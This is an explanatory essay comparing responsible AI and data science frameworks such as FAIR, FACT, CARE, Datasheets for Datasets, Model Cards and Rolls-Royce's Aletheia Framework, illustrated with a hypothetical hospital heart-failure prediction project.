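# Responsible AI and data science frameworks: why they are hard to compare, and whether one matrix could compare them

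## What responsibility frameworks are and why they are hard to compare

A responsibility framework is a document that sets out how people should do data science or AI work responsibly. *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025) uses "frameworks" to cover guidelines, principles, best practices, standards and regulations. Companies, universities, standards bodies, governments and international organisations all write frameworks. Anyone who has to follow more than one must work out how they relate to each other, which is difficult.

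Take a university and a hospital that want to predict which heart-failure patients are most likely to die, so that doctors can give those patients more attention. Urovi, Celebi and colleagues (2023), in *TAPS Responsibility Matrix*, use this hypothetical project as their worked example. The team trains models on doctors' notes and medical records, then tests the result in a randomised trial with 100 patients. Suppose someone hands the team five documents on the first day:

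- the FAIR principles, under which research data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable;
- Datasheets for Datasets, a form with questions about a dataset's origin, contents and uses;
- the Aletheia Framework, a toolkit from the engineering company Rolls-Royce that covers 32 aspects of an AI project;
- ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI;
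- the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data.

Some of the duties clearly repeat. For example, a careful description of the patient records serves both FAIR and the datasheet. Other duties seem to conflict but may not. In the worked example, the team plans to share data along FAIR lines so that other scientists can reproduce the findings, but it admits that it cannot guarantee full anonymity in the doctors' notes. FAIR does not necessarily conflict with the GDPR here, because it allows access to be restricted through authentication and authorisation, so data can be FAIR without being open to everyone. A newcomer would not know that from the word "accessible". The team has to settle questions like this for each of the ten pairs that the five documents make.

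### Types of framework and the four scopes

The five documents belong to different types. A principle names a quality the work should have, such as reusable data, and mostly leaves open how to achieve it. A tool is something a team fills in or works through, such as a datasheet or a checklist. A standard is a specification that a standards body has agreed and published, and following it is voluntary unless a law or a contract requires it. A law applies whether or not anyone has signed up to it, and an authority can enforce it, for example with fines. Laws and other enforceable rules are called binding instruments. Frameworks that tell people what they should do but carry no legal penalty for a breach are called guidance.

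People do not even sort frameworks into types the same way. Allison-Hope and colleagues group their examples by who wrote them (governments, multilateral bodies, collaborations, single companies or academics). This puts the EU AI Act, which is law, in the same group as the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement from a 2023 summit. The consultancy Oxera (2026), following categories from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), sorts mainly by legal force. Its four groups are laws enacted by a legislature, binding regulations that needed no parliamentary approval, guidance on how to implement a rule, and voluntary principles. The last group also includes codes of practice and any other voluntary framework, so it could contain both a broad statement of values and a detailed technical standard.

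Urovi and colleagues propose a different starting point, which is to look at what a framework covers. They distinguish four scopes:

- Actors are the people and organisations involved in a project or affected by it, such as the hospital, the researchers and the heart-failure patients.
- Objects are what the project uses or produces, such as the patient records and the predictive model.
- Processes are the steps by which people make, test and maintain the objects, such as removing names from the records or running the trial.
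- Impacts are the intended and unintended effects of the project, such as more care for high-risk patients, or doctors who come to rely too much on the model.

Urovi and colleagues considered counting AI systems as actors but decided against it because an AI system is not a legal person. They say they will revisit the definition if that changes. In the heart-failure project, the model is therefore an object, no matter how much its output influences a doctor's decision. The four scopes are the columns of the matrix that the paper is named after, and the rows are transparency, accountability, privacy and confidentiality, and societal values.

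### How many frameworks there are

Nobody has a single reliable total. Several groups publish counts, but each has its own idea of what one item is.

Early reviews dealt with AI ethics guidelines. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena surveyed those in circulation in 2019, and a later review, *Worldwide AI Ethics*, covered 200 guidelines and recommendations. *Ten simple rules for building and maintaining a responsible data science workflow* (Stoudt, Jernite and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar proliferation of ethical guidelines, checklists and teaching materials in data science.

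The largest current figure comes from the OECD's Policy Navigator, a database of public AI policies. When the OECD announced the redesigned database, it reported over 1,300 initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and international organisations. By 2026, the figure in its *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit* had reached 2,297 initiatives, along with 1,091 documents. Only some of these initiatives set rules for responsible use; others cover research funding, computing infrastructure and skills programmes. Government contact points submit entries voluntarily, and the OECD does not vet them for effectiveness. One entry is the Navigator itself, listed as an active, non-binding initiative that began in 2019 (OECD, 2025). Some of the recent growth reflects better collecting, since OECD staff planned to search for missing initiatives before the toolkit's first release.

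A second count uses documents from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, standards and similar texts kept by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, classified over 950 of its documents in October 2025, and CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) put the number at over 1,000 the following April. Most of these documents are American. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, found 684 that came from US federal authorities and had their last major activity between January 2020 and January 2026. These include proposals as well as enacted rules. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns in its *AI Governance Map* that the collection does not represent the world. The archive also usually leaves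 out general laws that merely have implications for AI, so it would probably exclude the GDPR, which the hospital team must obey.

A third count is of countries. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries and jurisdictions using data from November 2023 to September 2025, and found that some 126 of the governments showed a commitment to responsible AI. A country adds one to that total whether it has one policy or a dozen. A company's internal checklist would add nothing, because the index covers national governance and does not directly assess company conduct.

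Risk taxonomies classify what can go wrong with AI. When researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began their AI Risk Repository, they searched more than 17,000 records and found 43 such taxonomies, from which they took over 700 risks, according to MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reports over 1,700 coded risks after an update that added nine frameworks. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) reports at least 74 taxonomies. Many of these are not responsibility frameworks in the strict sense, because a taxonomy need not tell anybody what to do, but people who write about "AI frameworks" often include them.

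Adding the four figures would therefore produce a meaningless number. The growth seems real only in a limited sense, and only if a single database kept its rules and collecting effort fixed. The published totals do not show that any did.

 

### The claim that frameworks are incommensurable

The paper by Urovi and colleagues contains a short passage that goes further than saying comparison is difficult. It concerns three frameworks from industry: Datasheets for Datasets, which they credit to Microsoft; Model Cards, Google's structured summaries of machine-learning models; and the Aletheia Framework. Urovi and colleagues treat the three as representative of efforts to promote responsibility in data science, and they make four assertions about them:

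- Experienced practitioners with extensive backgrounds in responsibility developed each one.
- Each is mainly prescriptive, but no enforceable penalties stand behind it, except where compliance with the GDPR is at stake.
- None reflects all the variables that influence data science projects in academia and business.
- They neither compete nor work together. Like the blind men in the fable of the elephant, each gives its own view, and these views are "usually incommensurable with each other".

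Two things are incommensurable when they have no common measure. Philosophers distinguish several kinds of incommensurability, but Urovi and colleagues do not specify which they mean. They also give no example of two provisions that resist comparison, so they offer no argument for the fourth assertion. The elephant is an odd choice of image because the blind men touch different parts of one animal, and a person who could see it would have little trouble fitting their reports together. The image illustrates partial views, which is a weaker but more believable complaint than incommensurability.

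The rest of the paper fits the weaker reading better. Urovi and colleagues place FAIR, Datasheets for Datasets, and FACT (a set of principles on fairness, accuracy, confidentiality and transparency) on a single matrix, which would make little sense if the frameworks had nothing in common. The matrix omits Model Cards and Aletheia, the other two frameworks in the claim, so the paper does not directly test the claim for them.

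The claim of incompleteness has some support. According to infoDOCKET's *New Research Resource From MIT CSAIL* (2024), the MIT researchers found that even the most thorough risk framework missed about 30% of the risks that appeared across all the frameworks they reviewed. That finding applies to lists of risks, though, and a datasheet is not meant to be one. The description "mainly prescriptive" is even less precise, because a datasheet consists of questions, and Urovi and colleagues acknowledge later in the paper that some frameworks are descriptive.

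The wording above comes from the preprint of February 2023. The *Journal of Responsible Innovation* published *TAPS Responsibility matrix* (2024) on 2 December 2024. The word "incommensurable" appears in neither version's abstract. A related claim changed between the two abstracts. In 2023 it was that no current framework could "fully express" the responsibilities of a data science project, and in 2024 it was that none focuses on them.

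### Practical obstacles to comparison

Even a reader who doubts the strong claim may find two frameworks hard to compare, because they often apply to different units. A datasheet describes one dataset, the TAPS matrix covers a project, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, while much of the EU AI Act concerns individual AI systems. If the hospital team combines two datasets into one model, it may need two datasheets, one completed matrix, and separate management arrangements at the university and the hospital. An auditor could learn little from a complete set of datasheets about whether either organisation manages its AI well.

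It can also be unclear who is supposed to act. Urovi and colleagues criticise FACT for not specifying who in an organisation must answer its four guiding questions. When the OECD tested a policy questionnaire on governments, European delegates wanted to know whether a measure applied to the public or the private sector, and to developers of AI or to the organisations that deploy it. Allison-Hope and colleagues point out that a developer knows more about how a system was trained, while a deployer knows more about its inputs and outputs in use. For the heart-failure model, a duty to "monitor the model" that names neither developer nor deployer could leave the university and the hospital each waiting for the other. This is probably the easiest obstacle to remove, since the people who write a framework can name its audience.

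Differences in the level of detail are harder to resolve. Allison-Hope and colleagues distinguish high-level processes, such as a general duty to assess and reduce risks, from detailed requirements for a specific technology, such as a technical standard for recording where a photograph or video came from. They want a mix of both, because detailed rules go out of date quickly and general ones can fail to address a particular problem. But a general duty can appear to match a detailed one when it only mentions the same subject. Hung and colleagues dealt with this by scoring the coverage of each risk on a three-point scale of no coverage, a brief mention, or explicit measures with clear procedures. For nearly every type of risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it reached the top score, which a comparison table with simple ticks would not have shown.

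The lack of practical detail also affects the people meant to use the frameworks. Fest, Wieringa and Wagner studied data professionals in the Dutch public sector and police, and found that ethical and legal frameworks were disconnected from everyday work. *Responsible and accountable data science*, an overview of the collection that includes their study, attributes this partly to the frameworks' limited practicality.

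Frameworks are also hard to compare because they use the same words differently. In FACT, transparency means clarifying answers until they become indisputable. In the TAPS matrix, it includes identifying who takes part in a project and what interests they have. If the hospital team explained every prediction but didn't disclose who funded the model, it would satisfy FACT's meaning but not the TAPS matrix's. Labels can change even within one group's work. Urovi and colleagues, for example, first called their accountability row "governance". The meaning of "system" also varies. In the EU AI Act, an AI system is a particular piece of technology, but Allison-Hope and colleagues, who recommend the system as a unit of analysis, mean the whole network of companies and services through which a risk can spread.

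Shared definitions would help with this, but they would not settle where each item belongs. During the OECD's tests of an early questionnaire based on principles, people were unsure whether regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, belonged under governance or the policy environment. The OECD switched to headings that match how governments divide their work. Risk taxonomies have the same problem on a larger scale. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* contrasts IBM's, which follows the stages of an AI system's life, with a Chinese framework that sorts risks by their source. Biased training data could correctly go under "data collection" in the first kind of scheme and under "data" or "algorithms" in the second.

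The remaining obstacle is that frameworks differ in legal force, which better wording cannot change. The hospital team can leave a datasheet question blank unless a law or contract requires an answer, but if it mishandles patient data, the GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of annual worldwide turnover or EUR 20 million (Allnutt and Maslowska, 2025). Both may cover the same facts, such as how the team obtained patients' data. A comparison by subject would then show a match, even though the consequences of getting it wrong are very different. Binding rules can also be hard to compare with each other. Allison-Hope and colleagues expect AI companies to face many "similar-but-slightly-different" requirements in the coming years. A company that treats two of these as identical may break one of them, but handling each separately may mean doing much of the same paperwork twice.

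## FAIR and FACT: principles for data written by researchers

FAIR and FACT both came out of academic research in the mid-2010s. FAIR covers how researchers store and describe data so that others can reuse it. FACT covers how they analyse data without misleading or harming people. The heart-failure team could do very well on one and badly on the other.

### The fifteen parts of FAIR

Participants in a 2014 workshop in Leiden drafted the FAIR principles, and a working group refined them. *The FAIR Guiding Principles for scientific data management and stewardship* (Wilkinson, Dumontier and colleagues, 2016) gave the first formal account. GO FAIR's *FAIR Principles* page lists the 15 sub-principles under the four letters. Suppose the heart-failure team deposits its patient records in a repository, an online archive for research data. It also writes metadata, information about the data such as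 who collected it and when.

To make the dataset findable, the team obtains a globally unique and persistent identifier for it (F1), such as a DOI, a code that still leads to the dataset if the repository rearranges its website. The team writes rich metadata (F2), for example the years covered and how staff measured each variable. The metadata must contain the dataset's identifier (F3) so that software can match the two, which may be in separate files. A searchable index also has to list the dataset and its metadata (F4).

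The accessibility principles apply once someone has found the dataset. Software should be able to use the identifier to retrieve the data or metadata through a standard communications protocol (A1), such as HTTPS, which web browsers use. The protocol must be open, free and possible for anyone to implement (A1.1), and it must allow logins and permission checks where necessary (A1.2). The metadata must stay available even if the hospital deletes the records (A2).

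FAIR data need not be open, as the permission checks in A1.2 imply. In *Cloudy, increasingly FAIR*, several of FAIR's original authors define the A as "Accessible under well defined conditions" and name personal privacy as a legitimate reason to restrict access. Wilkinson and colleagues had already said that highly sensitive data can be FAIR to a high degree through its metadata alone. The team could publish a full description of the data and clear instructions for requesting access, but keep the records restricted.

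Interoperable data can be combined with other data. The team needs a formal, shared language for representing knowledge (I1), such as RDF, which breaks information into simple statements that software can process. The vocabularies the team uses should also follow FAIR principles (I2), so that a diagnosis code in the records means the same thing to another hospital. Links to other datasets should specify how the datasets are related (I3), for example "derived from the 2019 admissions data" rather than just "see also".

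The last group covers reuse, which is the purpose of the other three. The dataset needs many accurate and relevant descriptive attributes (R1), a clear licence (R1.1) and detailed provenance (R1.2), and it needs to meet the standards of its field (R1.3). Provenance is the history of the data, such as which hospital system the records came from and how the team removed patients' names.

Much of this detail is needed because software will read the description as well as people. A program might not be able to work out what a column called "EF" contains, though a cardiologist could. Wilkinson and colleagues want software to be able to identify a dataset that is new to it, judge whether the dataset is useful for the task, check whether the licence and consent terms permit its use, and act accordingly. They treat this as a matter of degree and say that the principles are not a standard or a specification.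 A team can adopt the principles one at a time and in any combination, so it is easy to start using FAIR but hard to measure how far a team has followed it.

### The four questions of FACT

FACT comes from the computer scientist Wil van der Aalst, who led a Dutch initiative called Responsible Data Science, though one passage in Urovi and colleagues credits it to a community organised by the Association for Computing Machinery. In *Green Data Science* (2016), van der Aalst compared the harms of careless data use to pollution. *Responsible Data Science*, a 2017 editorial by van der Aalst, Bichler and Heinzl, presents fairness, accuracy, confidentiality and transparency as four questions. A longer 2017 paper by van der Aalst, with the same main title, describes the technical work behind each.

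The fairness question is how to avoid unfair conclusions "even if they are true". An insurer may correctly find that men make more claims, but rejecting them for that reason may still be unfair. The technical work consists of discovering discrimination in past decisions and preventing it in new ones. Deleting the column for sex is not enough, because other columns may correlate with it. Analysts can instead rebalance or relabel the training data, add a constraint to the learning algorithm (such as similar rejection rates for men and women), or adjust the finished model. These methods often need the sensitive column that a cautious team would have deleted, and they often make the model somewhat less accurate.

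The accuracy question is how to give answers with a guaranteed level of accuracy. One danger is testing too many hypotheses on the same data. If the heart-failure team tests 20 unrelated blood markers with no connection to survival, each at the usual 5% significance level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false discovery. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each marker would need a p-value of at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025.

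Van der Aalst also gives the example of a government that looks for terrorists by searching for pairs of people who were in the same hotel on two different days. He assumes 18 million citizens who each visit a hotel once every 100 days on average, 1,800 hotels and 1,000 days of records. Chance alone would then produce about 250,000 suspicious events. Even with perfect data, a handful of real plots would be lost among them.

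Confidentiality means answering questions without revealing secrets. Removing names only deals with direct identifiers. A combination such as age, sex and employer can also identify a person, and so can a summary table. If the trial included only one woman over 90, a table of deaths by age and sex would reveal whether she died. Analysts can remove variables, group values into broader categories or add random noise, but each makes the data less useful. They also have to consider what someone could learn by linking the data to another source.

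The aim of transparency is to clarify answers until they are indisputable. Van der Aalst imagines three systems that reject an application from a man called John. The first gives no reason, the second reveals its decision rules, and the third also tells John that he was rejected because he is male and over 50. Van der Aalst ranks the third as the most transparent, which seems right, but its explanation doesn't make the decision indisputable, because it gives John a strong reason to challenge the decision as unfair. Transparency also requires a link from each result back to the original data, so that others can reproduce the analysis.

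### One dataset under both frameworks

Suppose the team has followed every FAIR sub-principle and now trains its model. Women make up a tenth of the patients, and the model misses many of the women at high risk. The team tried 20 markers and reports only the one that worked. A published table reveals the outcome of the one woman over 90, and doctors receive a risk score with no explanation. The project fails on all four FACT questions, but the dataset is still as FAIR as before, since no FAIR sub-principle covers what people conclude from the data. Most of these are failures of the analysis, but the shortage of women is a flaw in the dataset itself, which FAIR allows as long as the metadata describes it.

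Another team could follow the FACT principles but not the FAIR ones. It works entirely inside the hospital's secure system. It compares error rates for men and women, corrects for multiple tests, hides small groups in its tables, gives doctors reasons for each score and keeps a log from which the hospital can reproduce every result. But the records are in an internal folder with no persistent identifier, so an outside researcher could not discover that the dataset exists. The dataset also has no licence, and only local staff understand its column names.

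The vocabulary hides this difference, because several of the same words appear in both frameworks with different meanings:

| Word | In FAIR | In FACT |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | An acronym, with no reference to equal treatment | Free of unacceptable discrimination |
| Accurate | Metadata that describes the data correctly | Results that are reliable and come with a measure of uncertainty |
| Provenance | The history of the dataset | A trail from a result back to the data |

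According to van der Aalst and colleagues, FAIR deals with the practical issues of sharing data, while FACT deals more with foundational scientific challenges. In terms of the TAPS matrix, FAIR is mainly about objects and FACT mainly about processes.

Both FAIR and van der Aalst's paper include logins and permission checks, FAIR as part of a proper route to the data and the paper as a way to protect confidentiality. One well-designed system could serve both purposes. The two aims conflict in at least one way, because richer metadata makes the patient records easier to reuse, but a precise description of a small group of patients can help someone identify them. FAIR lets the data owner decide how to balance reuse against that risk.

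### CARE and the question of who decides

FAIR leaves such decisions to the owner by design. *Cloudy, increasingly FAIR* states that the principles do not address moral and ethical issues about the openness of data. This gap is serious for Indigenous peoples because other institutions control most of the data about them and their lands. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance released the CARE principles in September 2019 to complement FAIR. Carroll, Herczog and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalizing the CARE and FAIR Principles for Indigenous data futures*, argue that FAIR makes sharing easier but ignores power differences and the history of how the data was collected.

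CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. If the heart-failure records included many patients from one Indigenous community, FAIR would require a clear procedure for granting access. Under CARE, the community should have authority over that procedure and benefit tangibly from the research. The hospital would also be responsible for helping the community build its capacity to use data, and the community's ethics should guide later uses.

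A dataset can satisfy either FAIR or CARE without satisfying the other. Carroll and colleagues report that many datasets are becoming FAIR without any steps towards CARE, while tribal databases often follow community protocols but lack the metadata that FAIR requires. The two frameworks are compatible, however. New Zealand's Integrated Data Infrastructure has an access protocol based on Indigenous concepts that is meant to satisfy both. Traditional Knowledge Labels also put some of CARE into metadata, using digital tags that state a community's conditions for use.

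Checking compliance with CARE is harder. A researcher working alone can assess a dataset against FAIR, but assessing it against CARE requires talking to the people concerned. In 2021 Carroll and colleagues knew of no process for assessing whether a project met CARE, and hoped for one by 2022. In November 2026 Campolongo, Sokol and colleagues offered a partial answer in *From FAIR to AI-FAIR*. They consider FAIR necessary but not sufficient for scientific work with AI, and their automated evaluator for ecological datasets includes a separate score for ethics and CARE, based on governance metadata such as recorded permissions and restrictions. Such metadata can show that someone documented a community's consent, but probably not whether the community benefited.

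### How people check FAIR compliance

There are many methods for assessing whether data are FAIR. A working group found 13 in 2018 and spent 18 months on a common set of criteria, which it completed in 2020, but the number of methods kept growing. *Comparing FAIR Assessment Tools and their Alignment with FAIR Implementation Profiles*, by Valdestilhas, Windhouwer and colleagues, cites a comparison of 20 tools with a total of 1,180 metrics, and a registry that listed 30 tools and services by April 2025. Many are programs that take a dataset's web address or DOI, read the metadata and return a score.

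FAIR assessment tools often give the same dataset different scores. Chen and Pai (2026), in *AgentFAIR*, ran several tools on 50 geospatial datasets and converted the results to a scale from 0 to 100. The scores for a typical dataset had a standard deviation of 15 points, and in the worst case it was 30. Lu, Wein and Werth (2026), in *Measuring FAIR Data Compliance in German Energy Research*, scored 384 datasets with two popular tools, F-UJI and FAIR-Checker. The choice of scale changed which tool gave the higher average for reusability. F-UJI's average was 48% higher than FAIR-Checker's using points, but 4% lower using F-UJI's own maturity levels.

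In contrast, Stellmach and Muzoora found that the same two tools gave similar scores, but they tested only three genomic files. The larger studies are more convincing, and the reasons the tools disagree are fairly clear. Lu and colleagues suggest that F-UJI benefits from metadata held by the repository, while FAIR-Checker relies on the dataset's web page, which is often less complete. The tools also turn the same sub-principle into different tests. For example, one tool that Valdestilhas and colleagues examined tests F4, the requirement of a searchable index, by checking whether Bing can find the data.

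Valdestilhas and colleagues tested two FAIR assessment tools on two datasets, a collection on the Awetí language and Dutch records of jobs and wages. The tools agreed on seven of their ten shared metrics for the language collection and on half for the wage records. Both gave the wage records the higher score (71% against 17% on one tool), even though researchers need approval to use those records. This supports the claim that FAIR does not mean open. The scores are weaker evidence about the quality of the language collection, because the tools mostly failed to recognise the specialised metadata format its archive uses.

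Language models may help with such cases. Chen and Pai use a separate model-based evaluator for each of 13 sub-principles (they omit the general A1 and R1) and add a critic that checks the evidence. On 15 datasets, the system matched the majority view of human experts in 82% of judgements, at about five US cents per dataset. Agreement among the experts themselves was 0.71, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Better software could therefore remove some of the disagreement, but part of it comes from the principles, which their authors left open to interpretation.

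The studies agree more on where datasets are weak. Interoperability scored lowest in both the geospatial and the energy data. In Chen and Pai's sample, it scored 45%, compared with 80% for findability. *Systematic FAIRness Assessment of Open Voice Biomarker Datasets for Mental Health* (2025) also found consistently high findability across 27 health datasets, with lower and more uneven scores on the other FAIR principles. This is likely because a good repository supplies identifiers and indexing automatically, but someone who knows the data has to choose the vocabularies.

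These scores matter more as FAIR becomes a condition of research funding. The G20 endorsed the principles in 2016, and according to *The challenges of research data management in cardiovascular science*, a German position paper, funders, journals and policymakers increasingly require them. The paper leaves researchers to decide how to comply. A funder that wanted to enforce a minimum FAIR score would also have to specify the tool and the scale. Otherwise, the heart-failure team could pass or fail depending on which tool the funder used.

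## Datasheets, Model Cards and the Aletheia Framework: guidance from industry

Datasheets for Datasets, Model Cards and the Aletheia Framework each come with a form to fill in, unlike FAIR and FACT, which describe the qualities that data and analyses should have. Urovi and colleagues described these three industry frameworks as usually incommensurable. Aletheia has the widest scope of the three, because its worksheet covers an AI project from the business case to monitoring after launch.

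### Datasheets for Datasets

In the electronics industry, every component comes with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed the same for the data used in machine learning. The people who create a dataset write the datasheet, mainly for people who are deciding whether to use it. The questions fall into seven groups:

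- Motivation: who created the dataset, for what purpose, and who paid for it?
- Composition: what does each record represent, what errors are there, which subpopulations are included, and could someone identify individuals?
- Collection process: how did the team acquire the data, how much did it pay the people who collected it, and did the data subjects consent?
- Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling: what did the team change, and did it keep the raw data?
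- Uses: what have people used the dataset for, and what should they not use it for?
- Distribution: who will receive the dataset, how, and under what licence?
- Maintenance: who looks after the dataset, will they correct errors, and how long may they keep personal data?

Gebru and colleagues want creators to read all the questions before collecting any data. If the heart-failure team saw the question about subpopulations early enough, it might notice that women make up only a tenth of its patients and add records from a second hospital. If the team answered the question after training the model, the answer could only serve as a warning. This is also why Gebru and colleagues oppose automating the process, since software could fill in the form without anyone thinking about the answers. They also say the questions are not meant to be "complete or prescriptive".

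An early draft of the datasheet questions had a separate section on legal and ethical considerations. Gebru and colleagues tried the questions on product teams at two large American technology companies, found that teams tended to avoid that section, and moved its questions into the other groups. On the advice of lawyers, they also replaced questions about legal compliance with factual ones. The heart-failure team therefore has to describe how it asked patients for consent, and a lawyer can judge whether that complied with the GDPR. An honest answer could still incriminate the team, and Gebru and colleagues accept that a datasheet may expose an organisation to legal risk.

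They also wrote a sample datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of news photographs released in 2007 for research on face recognition. They chose it largely because its creators had documented it well. The dataset contains 13,233 images, and according to a later study, 77.5% of the people are male and 83.5% are white. The datasheet has much less information about how the creators treated those people. The answer is "Unknown" on whether there was an ethical review, whether anyone analysed the potential impact on the people shown, and whether anyone notified them. A later answer, however, says that nobody explicitly told them about the dataset. The datasheet also gives two totals for the number of people, 5,749 and 5,649. The first is probably right, because it equals the 1,680 people with several images plus the 4,069 with one.

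If a well-documented dataset leaves this much unknown, an average one probably leaves more. The mistakes also show that the answers may go unchecked. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet is not proof of what a dataset contains.

### Model Cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed a document of one or two pages to accompany each released model. Gebru was again a co-author, and most of the team worked at Google. The card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The expected readers include developers, policymakers and people affected by the model, who might use the card to seek a remedy.

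Factors are things that could change how well the model works, such as the patient's sex, the equipment that took a measurement or the conditions in which staff use the model. The developer lists the factors likely to matter and those it tested, and explains any difference. For example, the heart-failure team might suspect that its model works less well for patients with kidney disease but have no test data showing which patients have it. The card should then list kidney disease as a relevant factor that the team did not evaluate.

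Results should be broken down by these factors because an average can hide a serious failure. Suppose the test data include 100 patients who died, 90 men and 10 women, and the model had flagged 81 of the men and 4 of the women as high-risk. It flagged 85% of these patients overall, but 90% of the men and only 40% of the women.

Mitchell and colleagues also want results for combinations of groups, such as older women. They cite a 1976 lawsuit that accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges rejected the claim because the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory jobs. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men. Similarly, a model could have acceptable error rates for women and for older patients but a very high one for older women.

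Smaller groups, however, give less reliable results. With only ten women, the 95% confidence interval around the 40% figure runs from about 12% to 74%. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reporting such intervals where possible. A hospital could see from this one that the team needs more data on women before anyone can say how badly the model performs for them.

The choice of error measure matters as well. One of the two sample cards describes a model that detects smiles in photographs. When it labelled a face as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. It also missed more of the real smiles among men as a whole. Reporting only one of these measures could give a misleading picture of the model's errors.

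The other sample card is for a Google-affiliated tool that scores comments for toxicity. The tool's first version performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and its fifth did better, so Mitchell and colleagues recommend a new card with every release. When training data is proprietary, as it is here, developers are supposed to give at least basic details of how groups are distributed in it, but even this sample card only names some sources and explains the labels.

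### The Aletheia Framework

Rolls-Royce built Aletheia for its own use. In *Rolls-Royce's Aletheia Framework*, Lee Glazier, who led the work, told UNSW BusinessThink that it began about four years earlier in response to possible job losses from automation. The company consulted its unions, drew on the safety procedures for its jet engines, and published the framework in December 2020. According to Rolls-Royce's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2020), executives and boards must provide evidence that they have rigorously considered 32 facets of an AI project.

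Rolls-Royce's *The Aletheia Framework 2.0* (2021), the current text, calls these facets "realisation principles". Nine concern social impact, including job changes, retraining, lost skills and effects on suppliers. Twelve concern accuracy and trust, such as whether the training data is representative and how much better the AI is than a human. The remaining eleven concern governance, including personal data, export controls and naming a business owner accountable for the outcomes.

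Each principle has a space for evidence. Rolls-Royce's *The Aletheia Framework 2.0 FAQ* allows anything from a written explanation to links to code or data, as long as the evidence is robust enough for the person who signs off the product. A team can skip a principle that does not apply, but should explain why. The company says the framework assumes "positive intent" and has little value if people complete it superficially.

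Five of the principles require checks while the system is running. One is a sense check, which compares outputs with the range staff would expect. Another repeatedly runs test data with known answers through the system. A third has a person or another independent method process some of the same data. The last two confirm that the right number of assessments took place and that no data was corrupted in transmission. TechInformed reports that, for its engine-monitoring service, Rolls-Royce processes data from half a million flights every 12 minutes and compares the result with the known answer to ten decimal places.

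The hospital could rerun a fixed set of old patient records every night. This would catch a faulty software update but not a change in the hospital's patients, because the test records would stay the same. The hospital would need the sense check or the independent check to detect that change. As the FAQ acknowledges, a failed check shows that something is wrong but does not identify the problem.

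#### A completed worksheet

Rolls-Royce publishes an example filled in by Musiio, a music start-up in Singapore whose AI tags songs with features such as key and tempo. Some of the evidence is specific, such as Musiio's report that people who tag thousands of tracks are 50–75% accurate, compared with around 90% for its AI. Musiio admits that a person can do better on a single track.

In other answers, Musiio avoids the question. Principle 12 requires training data to be good quality, representative and of known provenance. Musiio names some sources and stresses that it acquired the songs legally, which does little to show whether they are representative. On bias, it says that its AI cannot see what artists look like, but gives no error rates for different kinds of music. It keeps its source code and models secret from everyone except the two founders. It also declines to have an IT security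 expert approve its protections, because it cannot afford one and fears for its intellectual property. It marks four of the five data protection principles "Not relevant".

The worksheet is still useful because a potential customer can see that no outside expert has reviewed Musiio's security, which a general statement about responsible AI would probably not have revealed. But readers cannot check the accuracy figures.

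#### Revisions and use

Version 2.0 appeared in December 2021 with a new tool for assessing bias, and Rolls-Royce's *The Aletheia Framework* page still offered that version in May 2026. It is stricter than the original booklet, Rolls-Royce's *The Aletheia Framework* (2020), in some ways but more lenient in at least one. The company extended some duties from employees to the general public and from suppliers to customers. It also required training data to be representative, whereas the 2020 requirement covered only the data's provenance. But it no longer required the security expert to be certified.

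The revision also seems to have dropped a principle by mistake. In 2020, principle 28 covered confidential information, and principle 29 required a security expert to assess and approve all systems. In version 2.0, principle 29 repeats principle 28 word for word, which leaves 31 different principles and no general security review. Musiio answered the duplicate with "As above, 28".

There is little evidence about how widely people use Aletheia. *Updated AI ethics toolkit publishing in December* (Gorski, 2021) reported nearly 2,000 downloads, but a download does not mean anyone completed the worksheet. Within Rolls-Royce, screening questions exempt most projects. Glazier told UNSW BusinessThink that only around 0.1% of the company's projects may have an ethical impact and must go through the framework. That could be reasonable for an engineering company where most projects do not involve AI,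 but it makes the screening questions very important, and they are not among the 32 principles.

### One heart-failure model under all three

The heart-failure team could start with an Aletheia worksheet adapted for cancer care. According to Manchester Cancer Research Centre's *The ALETHEIA framework in radiation oncology*, this version began with a Twitter exchange between Rolls-Royce and an American oncologist. Rolls-Royce's template replaces the supply chain with patients, referring doctors and community care. It also adds a concern about the effect on communication between patients and professionals, and warns against alert fatigue, where staff receive so many warnings that they stop paying attention. Both concerns also apply to a model that flags high-risk heart patients.

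Much of what the team writes would appear in all three documents, under different headings:

| Fact about the project | Datasheet | Model card | Aletheia 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women are a tenth of the patients | Composition | Training data | Principles 12 and 15, on representative data and bias |
| The records come from one hospital | Collection process | Training data | Principle 12, on provenance |
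| The records contain health data | Composition | Ethical considerations | Principle 22, on personal data |
| The university built the model and the hospital uses it | Little or nothing, unless they also created the dataset | Model details and intended use | Principles 30 and 31, on accountability |
| The model misses many high-risk women | Perhaps under uses, as a warning | Quantitative analyses | Principle 11, on bias in algorithms |

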